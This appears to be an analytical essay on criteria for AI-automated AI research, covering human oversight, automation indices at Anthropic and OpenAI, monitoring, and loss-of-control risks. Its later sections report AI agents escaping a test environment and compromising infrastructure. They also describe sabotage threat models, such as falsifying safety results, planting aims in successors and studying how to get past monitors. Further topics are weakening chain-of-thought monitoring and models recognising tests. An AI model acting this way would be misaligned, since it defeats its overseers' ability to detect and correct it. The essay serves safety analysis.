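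The inputs may be too high as well. METR warns that AI may write longer code than the job needs, and that some of the biggest time savings may be on code worth only 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code. Cunningham and colleagues think the 4x figure is very likely an overestimate. Even if it were right, a company with a threshold of a doubling would have easily passed it for researcher uplift but perhaps not for acceleration.

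### Tools that cannot finish a project

Suppose AI tools do 90% of research work ten times faster than people, who still do the other 10% because the tools cannot choose a worthwhile question or tell when to abandon a failing approach. Under the square-root rule, research speeds up 2.3x, so the tools meet the uplift criterion, but they do not meet the autonomy criterion because projects would stall without people. If compute limits progress as much as in the table's last column, the speedup is only 1.5x and the tools meet neither criterion.

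A gain of this kind may also fade. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Many observers think such agents contribute to research but reach only the low-hanging fruit. If so, once the easy improvements have been found, people will have to find the harder ones without the agents' help.

Cunningham and colleagues describe how this could produce a "growth spurt". Suppose two processes each account for half of a system's computing cost, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI eliminated the cost of that process, the total would fall only by half. Progress would look fast while AI was making the improvements, then slow down once it had finished. A model could then meet a criterion based on outcomes because of a brief spurt, unless the developer specified how long the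 faster pace had to last.

### An AI team at the same price

Suppose a company replaces its researchers with an AI system that does the same work equally well for the same money, while the research budget and the compute for experiments stay fixed. The budget buys as much labour as before, so the pace of research does not change. The system meets Google's automation level, which requires only that the total cost be roughly comparable, but it does not accelerate research.

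Replacing people could even slow research down if chips were scarce. An AI team needs chips to run on, and if the company could not buy more, it would have to take them from other uses. If the team used a fifth of the chips meant for experiments and did no more work than the people had done, the pace under the square-root rule would be √0.8, or about 0.89, times what it was.

This standstill would probably not last unless compute were a severe limit. *From AGI to ASI* points out that a company can add computing power much faster than people can be trained, which takes years, so a company with enough money could soon enlarge its AI team. Running the AI also gets cheaper quickly. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. If the price fell tenfold, the old salary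 budget would buy ten times the labour, and the square-root rule would give a pace of 3.2x. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same extra labour would give a pace of 1.6x, and further price cuts would hardly help.

### One hour of human work a week

Suppose AI can do all but one hour of a 40-hour research week. If it works ten times faster than people, its 39 hours of work take 3.9 hours, and the whole job takes 4.9 hours. Labour speeds up 8.2 times, and by the square-root rule research goes 2.9 times faster, compared with 3.2 times under full automation. The missing hour makes little difference to the uplift criterion, but because of it the AI does not meet a strict autonomy criterion such as DeepMind's 2025 wording, "fully automate".

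The person's hour limits the speedup more as AI gets faster. At a hundred times human speed, AI would finish its part in 0.39 hours and be idle during the person's hour. Labour would speed up about 29 times instead of 100, and the speedup could not exceed 40 times however fast AI became.

Whether the model lacks an ability depends on why the company needs the person. If the person makes a decision that AI makes badly, such as which line of research to pursue, the model cannot do the whole job. If AI could make the decision just as well but company policy reserves it for a manager, the model can do the whole job and the company is choosing not to let it. The manager may also just approve what the AI has decided, without any real control.

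An autonomy criterion based on outcomes would treat all of these situations alike, because a person is still taking part in each. A company could therefore stay below the threshold indefinitely by having a person attend one meeting a week. A criterion based on ability avoids this loophole but is harder to test, because testers must determine what the AI would do without that person.

### Faster progress from hiring or more chips

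If a company doubles both its research staff and its chips, the square-root rule predicts that research will go twice as fast. AI has contributed nothing, so neither criterion is met, though a chart of the company's progress might look the same as if AI had caused the speedup. Growth on this scale is ordinary in the industry. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold a year. Much of that growth has gone into maintaining the pace of research as discoveries became harder.

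An uplift criterion therefore has to specify the cause of a speed-up as well as its size. This means comparing the company's actual pace with the pace it would have managed without the model, which nobody can observe.

Anthropic faced this problem with Mythos Preview. The company tracks model capability over time with a measure that combines many benchmarks, and the trend became steeper with the new model. The new slope was between 1.86 and 4.28 times the old one, depending on where Anthropic placed the break. Most of that range would count as a doubling if pace were the only test. Anthropic concluded that AI was not the cause, because it could trace the gains to particular advances that human researchers had made without meaningful help from the models of the time. The company had also investigated early claims of large gains due to AI and found that they did not hold up.

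Anthropic also noted that the measure is backward-looking. A model cannot help build itself, so a jump in capability at its release reflects help from earlier models. Any acceleration that Mythos Preview caused would show up only in later models.

Tracing particular advances is a reasonable way to look for a cause, but it can miss small time savings spread over thousands of tasks. If AI gave every researcher an extra hour a day, a human breakthrough might arrive months earlier without anyone knowing what the AI contributed. Outsiders also have to trust the company's judgment about which help was "meaningful".

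AI can help accelerate AI progress without doing any of the research. AI products earn money that pays for chips and staff, which speed up research. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their model. Google's definition of acceleration would probably exclude an AI model whose only contribution was its sales.

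## When human oversight of AI research is only nominal

To distinguish uplift from autonomy, an observer must be able to tell whether AI is helping a researcher or has replaced them, and job titles don't show this. A researcher who reads an AI system's plan, finds a mistake and sends it back is doing research with help, but one who approves fifty plans in a morning without reading them has stopped doing research, even though the company has a record of a human decision on every plan. Oversight is nominal when a person formally approves the AI's work but has too little time, knowledge or power to change the outcome.

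### From suggesting code to choosing the agenda

AI can take over research work gradually, and a company may use it in several of these ways at once.

| Role of the AI | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests | Offers code as the person types | Writes the program and accepts or rejects each suggestion |
| Executes | Carries out a specified task, such as fixing a bug | Chooses the task and checks the result |
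| Collaborates | Does large parts of a project | Directs the work closely and often steps in |
| Leads | Does most of a project from a general goal | Sets the goal, supervises and judges the result |
| Sets the agenda | Chooses which questions to study and which to drop | Approves the choices, or takes no part |

Further down the table, people make fewer decisions, but each one has larger consequences. Rejecting a suggested line of code affects a few seconds of work, while choosing a research question can commit months of work and a lot of compute. So a person who does 1% of the work may have much more than 1% of the control.

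But a division of labour doesn't show whether the human part makes any difference. A supervisor can be careful or careless in every row.

### Tests of a real human role

The most direct test is to remove the person and see whether the results change. A company could run some projects with a researcher who can step in and similar projects without one, then compare them. If both kinds turned out equally well, the researcher would not be improving the work, but might still prevent a disaster too rare to show up in a short trial.

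Understanding is easier to check, because a researcher who understands an experiment can explain its design and name a result that would have counted against the idea being tested. Someone who can only repeat the AI's summary cannot tell if the summary is wrong.

A company can also calculate the average time its reviewers spend on each decision by dividing their working hours by the number of decisions they make. An average of three minutes to check a week's work can show that oversight is nominal, but a longer average doesn't prove that it's real, since a reviewer may have a file open for an hour and pay it no attention.

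The rate at which people overrule the AI is harder to interpret. If they almost never do, either the AI is almost always right or nobody is checking its work. The company can find out which by planting known mistakes among the real results. If a reviewer approves eighteen of twenty planted mistakes, they aren't really checking the work. Frequent corrections are also weak evidence of real oversight if they only concern the labels on charts.

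Finally, the person must be able to stop the work. This requires technical access, the authority to use it, and a warning early enough to act on.

### Ten researchers and a thousand agents

Suppose ten researchers approve the output of a thousand agents. Each agent delivers two results in an eight-hour day, and properly checking one result takes half an hour. If the researchers spent the whole day checking, they would have 2.4 minutes for each of the 2,000 results. At half an hour each, they could check only 160, or 8%. Checking them all would take 125 researchers.

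The team could check 160 of the 2,000 results at random. That would give a good estimate of how often the agents make ordinary mistakes, but a single sabotaged result would have a 92% chance of going unchecked. Instead, the team could have another AI system pick the 160 most suspicious results. This might catch far more problems, but the researchers would then depend on that system's judgement for the other 1,840, and a system built on a similar model may miss the same faults as the agents.

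People also become less careful when a machine is usually right, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. They may miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, or follow bad advice despite evidence against it. In a flight-simulation experiment in the late 1990s, students with a reliable but imperfect automated aid missed more of the events it failed to flag than students who had no aid. Watching instruments is simpler than judging research, and researchers who plan to build on a result have a reason to check it. Still, if 99 of every 100 results are sound, someone who approves everything will be right 99% of the time and will rarely find out about the exception. Better agents could therefore make the 2.4-minute check even more superficial.

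### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, a prototype measure of how much of the company's AI research Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL3, AI "collaborates" and can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution by itself.

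Claude led under 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. In August it led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, so it collaborated on at least 64%. Anthropic found no work at AL5.

"Leads" may suggest more independence than the definition requires, since a person still supplies the prompt and supervises. The index measures how much Claude does, which is useful for tracking substitution, but it can't distinguish real from nominal oversight. Anthropic could give work the same rating whether its supervisor studied every result or barely looked.

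However, the method could overstate Claude's role. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from Slack messages and other internal documents, and the models could credit Claude with a decision that two researchers made over lunch and never wrote down. A constant bias would have raised the February figure too, so it could not easily explain such a steep rise. But the records may have changed, because agents that post regular updates leave more written records than people who think at a whiteboard. Anthropic could check for this by having outside researchers rate a sample of the same work.

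Anthropic's monitoring figures show more directly how little of the agents' activity people see. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An online monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. That month it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system examines what agents have already done and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person.

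The low blocking rate covers only safety checks, and researchers may reject many of Claude's other ideas and results without any monitor being involved. On safety, however, the company is in much the same position as the ten researchers who let an AI system choose what they read. People can examine 50 cases a week properly, but they depend on the software to pick the right 50.

Other evidence suggests that people still play a large part. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, a later Anthropic study found that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. This shows that the process requires a person, but not that the person thinks about the work, since an unconsidered approval also ends the wait. The study also found that setting up, directing and supervising AI grew from 10% of interactive AI sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring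 2026.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, too. This is mildly reassuring, because reviewers who approved everything unread would not hold anyone up. But it also gives the company a reason to review less. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that Anthropic already runs an automated Claude reviewer on all proposed code changes. If that reviewer removes simple errors first, people have more time for difficult ones, but if it replaces human review, only Claude will be checking the code that Claude writes.

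People who approve fewer of an AI agent's actions can still oversee it well. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users of Claude Code, the company's coding tool, more often let the agent act without asking, but also interrupt it more often. Someone who watches the work and steps in at the right moment may have more control than someone who clicks "approve" on every command. In the longest sessions, however, the time Claude Code worked before stopping nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45, so people have more to follow between stops.

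The best evidence on what would happen without people is an outside review by METR, which spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found human researchers still in control and using AI mainly as an assistant. METR also saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". In a post included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that one of METR's conclusions was that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If that is right, Anthropic would lose its most valuable results without its researchers, even if most of the routine work carried on.

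Outsiders can't fully check this conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. That is a sensible concern, but the removal leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. More broadly, *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that nearly all evidence on the automation of AI research comes from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees'. These evaluators could observe how people review the agents' work, which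 no index compiled from documents can show.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", its term for a system that does clearly specified research tasks for the people directing it, even tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By this definition, somebody else has to choose the task and define it well, which is often the hard part of research.

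By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, total agent time had been below total human time. The agent-workday count measures how long agents run, not what they achieve, so an agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach adds a full workday.

A ratio of 3.1 hours of agent work to each hour of researcher time is fairly modest. If researchers did nothing but supervise, they would have about 19 minutes to check each hour of agent work, compared with 36 seconds for the ten researchers with a thousand agents. But 3.1 is an average across the organisation, and some people use agents far more than others. The median researcher by agent use was using over $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the 90th percentile user over $7,000. Heavy users presumably have much less time to check each piece of work, unless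 they spend the money on a few very expensive tasks.

OpenAI also measured how often agents succeed at the tasks researchers actually give them. From January to July, success rates generally rose across several levels of difficulty, which OpenAI graded by how long a person would need. But people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

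So agents completed fewer than half of those successful tasks without help. Their unaided success rate across all tasks of that length is even lower, because some attempts fail. If agents succeeded at 60% of all such tasks, they would succeed without help at less than 30%. This is good evidence that researchers still matter within a single day's work. But some interventions may have been unnecessary, since an agent might have recovered by itself. A short answer to a question would also count as much as a complete change of approach.

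The sample also leaves out the tasks on which human judgement may matter most. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether each task had succeeded, and excluded those whose outcome was uncertain. A classifier can often detect whether a program runs, but it may take months to learn whether an experiment was worth doing.

OpenAI says that people there "still set our research priorities" and judge which ideas and results to pursue. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text that its coding agents produced. This is only weak evidence for the company's account, because planning takes few words. An agent could propose a project's direction in one paragraph and then write 50,000 lines of code to carry it out.

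Researchers now seem to get from agents some of the help they used to get from colleagues. Several OpenAI teams held office hours where researchers could bring experiments that weren't working. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions to work on other improvements. The same agents can therefore speed up the researcher with a broken experiment and replace part of the work of the colleague who used to help fix it. With fewer researchers attending office hours, experienced engineers also have fewer chances to notice that several teams have the same strange fault.

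OpenAI has shown that it has real power to stop its agents, though it used that power after they had done damage. On July 20, after discovering that the agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

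People had the power to stop a particular model, but doing so did not necessarily slow the research as a whole. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its most advanced model, Astra, because of the model's possible hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power for experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall, so the overall amount of experimentation in the workloads that OpenAI analysed hardly changed.

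### Control through goals and results

One reply is that people can have real control over research without carrying out any of the steps. The head of a large laboratory may not have run an experiment for years, but she still directs the research because she decides what the laboratory works on, which results to believe and which projects to end. In one of the futures Anthropic has sketched, according to The Decoder, people keep control of the direction while companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000.

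The ten researchers could work in this way if they organised their thousand agents into twenty projects and stopped approving individual results. Each researcher would direct two projects and could give each about four hours a day. They would choose the question, read the main findings, order an independent repeat of any experiment that a conclusion depends on, and decide whether the project should continue. With the same number of agents, this would be a much better use of ten people than 200 quick approvals each, because they would have time to understand their decisions and those decisions would affect the projects' direction.

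So the reply is right about direction but weaker on faults in the steps themselves. Agents told to improve a model's scores might do so in a way that leaves a flaw the scores don't reveal. The head of a human laboratory has some protection against this because her staff understand the details, have reputations of their own and can warn her when something looks wrong. A thousand copies of one model may share a blind spot or a reason to keep quiet.

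Even control over goals can become nominal. A manager who picks one of three projects proposed by the AI makes a real choice, but she may never learn what the AI left out. She also needs the knowledge to judge the results. HotHardware reports that Anthropic identifies "research taste", the sense of which problems are worth solving, as the gap in AI's abilities that still keeps people involved. Researchers have traditionally developed that sense by running experiments and seeing many fail, so the next generation may lack it if agents run all the experiments.

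An AI system can also meet some autonomy thresholds while people still control its goals. In Anthropic's imagined company, AI has replaced the labour of at least 9,900 people, and the remaining 100 are at least a hundred times as productive as before. The system would not meet a threshold for automating the whole pipeline, because people still choose what to study. But it could meet Google's automation level, which covers only the work of research teams, because human teams often get their goals from managers too.

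## Which criterion tracks loss of control

The argument that the autonomy criterion gives the better warning of loss of control has three premises:

1. People who carry out the steps of research can notice harmful changes to a model and stop them.
2. AI that speeds people up leaves them in those steps, while AI that replaces them takes them out.
3. No other safeguard yet does what those people do.

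If the premises hold, a laboratory loses its main protection when AI does all the research, even if progress is no faster than before, but not when AI only doubles the pace of research.

The argument is strongest when the danger is sabotage. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways in which an AI system with aims of its own could interfere with research. It could plant those aims in its successor through the training data it writes, falsify the results of safety experiments it runs, or leave the worst behaviour unreported when it grades another model. It could also use chips meant for experiments to study how to get past the company's monitors. In each case, a person doing the same step would have had a chance to notice the interference.

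The paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, who agreed on two thresholds.

| | AI automates most research | AI improves rapidly |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Doing without AI agents would cost the company more productivity than laying off half its researchers and engineers | AI can reach catastrophic abilities quickly, for example within a year, with little compute and little human help |
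| Main dangers | Sabotage of safety work, and unauthorised use of the company's computers | Safety measures and governments fall behind, and dangerous abilities spread |
| Minimum safeguards | Staff who thoroughly understand how the company trains and tests its models, and tools that detect misuse of compute | Rapid disclosure of new risks to the home government, and security against both thieves and the AI itself |

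This division supports autonomy as the criterion that tracks loss of control, since the paper lists sabotage under automation. But the paper defines rapid improvement differently from uplift. It must happen with "little human help", meaning no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills, so a large team of experts working five times faster with AI would not qualify.

### When speed outruns oversight

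People can stop a harmful change only if they find it in time. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bases the company's highest research threshold on the concern that a major acceleration in research could bring new risks, including risks to human control of the AI, faster than OpenAI's current oversight could identify and reduce them. This could happen whether people or AI did the research.

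Suppose a company produces a stronger model every 24 weeks, and its staff need six weeks to study how each one behaves. They finish 18 weeks before the next model arrives. If research goes twice as fast, they finish six weeks before it. If research goes five times as fast, a new model arrives every 4.8 weeks, before they have finished studying the last one. AI could speed up their study too, but it couldn't shorten the wait for a fault that appears only after a month of use.

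Outside bodies have the same problem. If AI progress ran at five times today's pace, a regulator that inspected a company every three months would find fifteen months' worth of change each time. Clymer and colleagues call this "adaptation lag". They noted in 2025 that the British and American government institutes that test AI models had no way to track models used only inside a company.

However, people who still do the research can slow it down, so speed endangers control mainly when a company feels unable to wait. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that two months later, the company cited the competitive disadvantage of that pause as a reason for common standards. A company that depends on its researchers can recover from going too fast if it is willing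 to accept that disadvantage, but one that has lost its researchers' expertise would also have to rebuild it.

Even with plenty of time, taking part in research doesn't guarantee that people will understand the result. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes AI as "grown more than designed". Large training runs are experiments, and their results sometimes surprise the people who run them. A model could therefore acquire a harmful tendency even if every step of its training looked sound. Involving people in the steps helps more against a fault introduced at a particular step, such as planted data, than against one that emerges from training as a whole.

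The problem would get worse with systems far beyond human ability. Anews reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, warned in November 2026 that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding. Neither criterion would be very useful for tracking loss of control over such a system, because people could be present at every step and still not understand what they saw.

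### How many steps uplift leaves to people

AI that greatly speeds up research has usually taken over most of it. With a fixed supply of chips and the square-root rule, AI that works at ten times human speed must do about 83% of the work to double the pace of research. People would still take part, but they would not be involved in most of the steps where they might have noticed a problem.

The risk of losing control then depends on which 17% of the work the researchers keep. If they spend that time reading training data and repeating safety experiments, they may catch a good deal of sabotage. If they spend it choosing projects and allocating chips, they will control the direction of the research but know little about what is in the code.

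Researchers may also have less attention to give each result. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-August the number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached its highest level since the company began tracking it in January 2025. A successful research tool should increase output in this way, but unless each experiment also needs less scrutiny, researchers are less likely to notice a fault in any one of them.

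Human involvement can also be nominal. In 2024, international scientists proposed that no AI system should be able to improve itself or other systems without "explicit human approval and assistance". Clymer and colleagues point out that it remains unclear what counts as meaningful approval. If "autonomy" means that people take no part, a company could lose control of its research long before it crossed the threshold.

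Their own definition of automation largely avoids this problem because it measures how much the company depends on its agents. The earlier arithmetic shows roughly where the threshold would lie. When AI does a share *s* of the work *k* times faster than people, a job that used to take one unit of time takes (1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*. Without the agents it would take 1 again. With half the staff, the human part would take twice as long, so the job would take 2(1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*. Losing the agents is the greater loss when

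1 > 2(1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*, which means *s* > 1 / (2 − 1/*k*)

If AI works ten times faster than people, *s* has to exceed about 53% to cross this threshold. Labour is then 1.9 times as fast, but under the square-root rule research is only 1.4 times as fast. The company would therefore cross the threshold well before its research pace doubled, and very long before AI could do all of the research.

The definition also doesn't count people who only approve things. Laying them off would not reduce the company's output, so the company could reach the threshold while still employing them. But output is a poor measure of safety. A researcher who finds one case of sabotage in three years adds nothing to productivity in most months, so by this test the company could easily do without her.

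A company with AI that can replace its researchers could still keep a large staff to inspect the agents' work, repeat their experiments and learn how the models behave. But full automation removes the commercial reason to employ these people. If an AI team costs as much as the researchers it replaces, keeping both doubles the cost, and a rival that keeps only the AI team can spend the difference on chips. The autonomy criterion is useful here because it marks the point at which a company can continue its research without paying for human oversight.

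### Whether monitoring can take over

Taking people out of research would matter less if something else caught the problems they catch. The most developed candidate is monitoring, and OpenAI's main method has been to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Pachocki explains that OpenAI rewards a model for its results but tries not to reward or punish the reasoning. Training then gives the model no direct incentive to hide a bad intention there.

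Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes other layers OpenAI has added: probes that look for patterns in a model's internal activity, reviewer models that examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents that read whole transcripts. OpenAI replayed the records of July's Hugging Face incident through the new system, which raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into the other company.

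That result is impressive, but the test was easy in two ways. OpenAI built the system already knowing what had happened, and recorded agents can't change their behaviour to avoid a new monitor. A breach during training in September is better evidence because the monitoring was running at the time. It flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began to look at the alert three minutes later. OpenAI can halt further output from its research models within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's safety policies.

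People reading the agents' work by hand would struggle to match those times. But both successes involved agents going where they were not allowed, which is fairly visible misbehaviour. An agent that falsifies a safety result does so within its permitted work, and the false result may look exactly like an honest one. A researcher who knows the experiment might doubt the result or repeat the experiment, but neither test shows that the monitors would.

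Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% extra compute. If all of that came out of experiments, the square-root rule implies that research would slow by roughly 9%. A company that AI had made twice as fast could accept this slowdown and still work much faster than before.

The reliability of chain-of-thought monitoring is the greater worry. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on it is "progressively diminishing". Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those exchanges, which blurs the line it wanted to keep between reasoning and supervised output. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and much more capable without writing any reasoning out, which leaves less for a monitor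 to read. Pachocki thinks better methods may overcome these problems, perhaps by combining written reasoning with signals from inside the network, but he still expects doubts about monitoring to increasingly hold back AI progress.

A more basic solution would be alignment, which means training AI to do what people would endorse even when nobody is watching. Pachocki describes two main approaches. Developers can reward good behaviour, which works well in the average case but depends on training having covered situations similar enough to the new one. They can also build on the decent behaviour a model has learned from human writing, but hard training on difficult goals can teach the model to compromise its principles to reach those goals. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) acknowledges that the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it depends heavily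 on isolating models from the internet during training.

Unlike other safeguards, safety cases test the company's reasoning rather than testing the model directly. The method comes from safety-critical industries (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI called true safety cases "an aspirational north star" because each new level of ability makes AI harder to analyse than an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

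OpenAI's guidelines cover reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes, but not internal or external deployment. A finished model that does the company's AI research is in internal deployment, so the guidelines omit the stage where research automation would matter most. OpenAI monitors internal use, but a safety case for the training run would not by itself show that the model could safely build its successor.

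A safety case also depends on people who understand the evidence. If AI agents designed the experiments, ran them and wrote up the results, they could have sabotaged the case. Clymer and colleagues therefore advise developers not to let AI assess safety evidence unless they have a compelling reason to trust the AI. Managers would struggle to find what is missing from a polished argument about work that no person has followed.

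By OpenAI's account, no AI yet did the researchers' job in late 2026. The company had a motive to stress the difficulty because it was campaigning for limits on the whole industry, but it had little commercial reason to admit that its main monitoring tool was getting weaker. Pachocki went further and wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

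In November Pachocki proposed a limit that depends directly on monitoring. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that developers would agree to keep AI below a set level of ability until they could understand and monitor it well enough, for example with a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. They would measure ability partly by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On OpenAI's main test set, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Newer models are below 0.8, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7.

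This limit would apply however much research AI did and however fast the research went. That is an advantage in guarding against loss of control, because the danger depends on the gap between what a model can do and what people can detect. But perplexity is a crude measure of ability, because developers use different test sets and letting a model reason for longer makes it more capable without changing its score. The Vanguard USA found no other developer that had agreed to the plan.

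### When staff can no longer refuse

Researchers also limit what the people in charge can do. Suppose the head of a laboratory wanted a model that secretly favoured him, perhaps by hiding his misconduct from the board. Staff would have to write the training data, run the experiments and fix what went wrong. Any of them could refuse, resign or tell someone. If the plan needed 50 people, each with an independent 5% chance of objecting, the chance that at least one would object is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. If AI did most of the work and the plan needed only three people, the chance would be 14%.

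Real colleagues don't decide independently. The head could choose loyal people, or divide the work so that few staff saw its purpose. Staff who object may be ignored. Still, a plan that needs many people is harder to keep secret and easier to obstruct.

Uplift weakens this check too. If AI made each researcher four times as productive, 13 people could do the work of 50, and the chance that someone objects would fall to 49%. But as long as the work needs skilled people, they can refuse to do it. With full automation, the head of the laboratory needs only access to the AI and the chips. Pachocki warns of extreme concentration of power once "a few people operating a large computer" can do what now takes thousands of experts.

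This differs from loss of control in the strict sense, because the few people in charge could still stop and direct their AI, although everyone else would have lost a check on them. It becomes loss of control if those few come to depend on the AI's advice about what to research and which results to believe, because they would then run the laboratory in name only.

An AI system could in principle refuse harmful work in place of the staff. Developers already train models to turn down harmful requests, and a research agent might decline to build a model with hidden loyalties. But its willingness to refuse would depend on its training, and the people it is supposed to restrain control that training. A model that overrules its operators for good reasons might also do so for bad ones.

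Companies can give more people the power to refuse. OpenAI's September guidelines propose that several senior managers review each training run's safety case and that any one of them can veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, another Chinese news report. The reviewers would include a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist. This is a stronger check than a single approval, but the reviewers are few and all work for the same company. They would also read a document about the run, whereas the researchers they stand in for would have seen the work.

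Competition between companies is another possible check. In People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, Altman and Brockman argue that it helps to prevent power from concentrating in a single organisation. That may be true, but competition doesn't restore the staff's influence within a company. It also makes a company reluctant to slow down or to pay for researchers it no longer needs. The autonomy criterion is therefore the better guide to concentration of power, though counting the people a project can't do without would be more direct than either criterion.

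By 2026 OpenAI was worried about both speed and replacement. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, the company warned in a blog post that AI might advance faster than people could understand or supervise, and that people might lose practical control as AI did more of the research. It added that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today".

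### Evading oversight before automating research

A model doesn't have to be a good researcher to escape control. In April 2026, Google added a level for "stealth and situational awareness" to its framework. Situational awareness here means the ability to find and use relevant facts about where and how the model is running, and stealth means the ability to get around basic oversight. A model reaches the level when it has enough of both that, without further safeguards, Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

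Google places the stealth level below both of its research levels, as the point where risks from misaligned AI may begin. DeepMind's warnings about Gemini 4 Argon fit that order, since they covered the stealth level but neither research level.

The level leads to a lighter response. Google calls it a "tracked" level, which means the harm would be significant but not severe. Once a model reaches it, Google periodically assesses the remaining risk, including from high-risk internal uses, considering the model's abilities and tendencies and the defences around it. Google adds safeguards if it finds the risk unacceptable, but it does not require a safety case or recommend a particular security level.

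Google gives chain-of-thought monitoring as an example of an added safeguard, but OpenAI says it can rely on this method less and less. Google's models may have more readable chains of thought than OpenAI's, but better pretraining and more complex tasks would tend to make both companies' models harder to monitor this way.

Google can also accept the risk if it judges that a model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. This is reasonable in principle, since an ability to deceive does no harm if the model never uses it. But the evidence is hard to trust at exactly this level, because a model that knows its situation may recognise a test and behave well during it. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's guidelines ask developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set limits on that rate.

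Kumari's *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* describes unauthorised actions by AI agents that affected real-world systems in 2026, before any developer had declared its research fully automated. People were later able to stop the agents and tighten their safeguards, so the incidents were not a lasting loss of control. But a company that waited until either research criterion was met before guarding against its own models would have acted too late for these incidents.

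A model that can evade oversight is still more dangerous if it is skilled at research, because doing research gives it access to the training of its successors. Under Google's current rules, such a model could do most of the company's AI research without a full safety case, as long as it could not replace a research team and had not substantially accelerated AI progress.

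## Which criterion tracks the spread of dangerous models

A model that meets only the uplift criterion multiplies the work of existing researchers, so a thief who steals its weights gains no research capacity without already having researchers. A thief with no researchers could still do AI research with a model that meets the autonomy criterion, because the model can do the researchers' work itself.

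To run the model, the thief also needs chips and the model's architecture, which is the design of the network that the weights fit into. RAND notes that a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. Improving the model takes more chips for experiments, and stealing a model doesn't provide them.

### Four possible thieves

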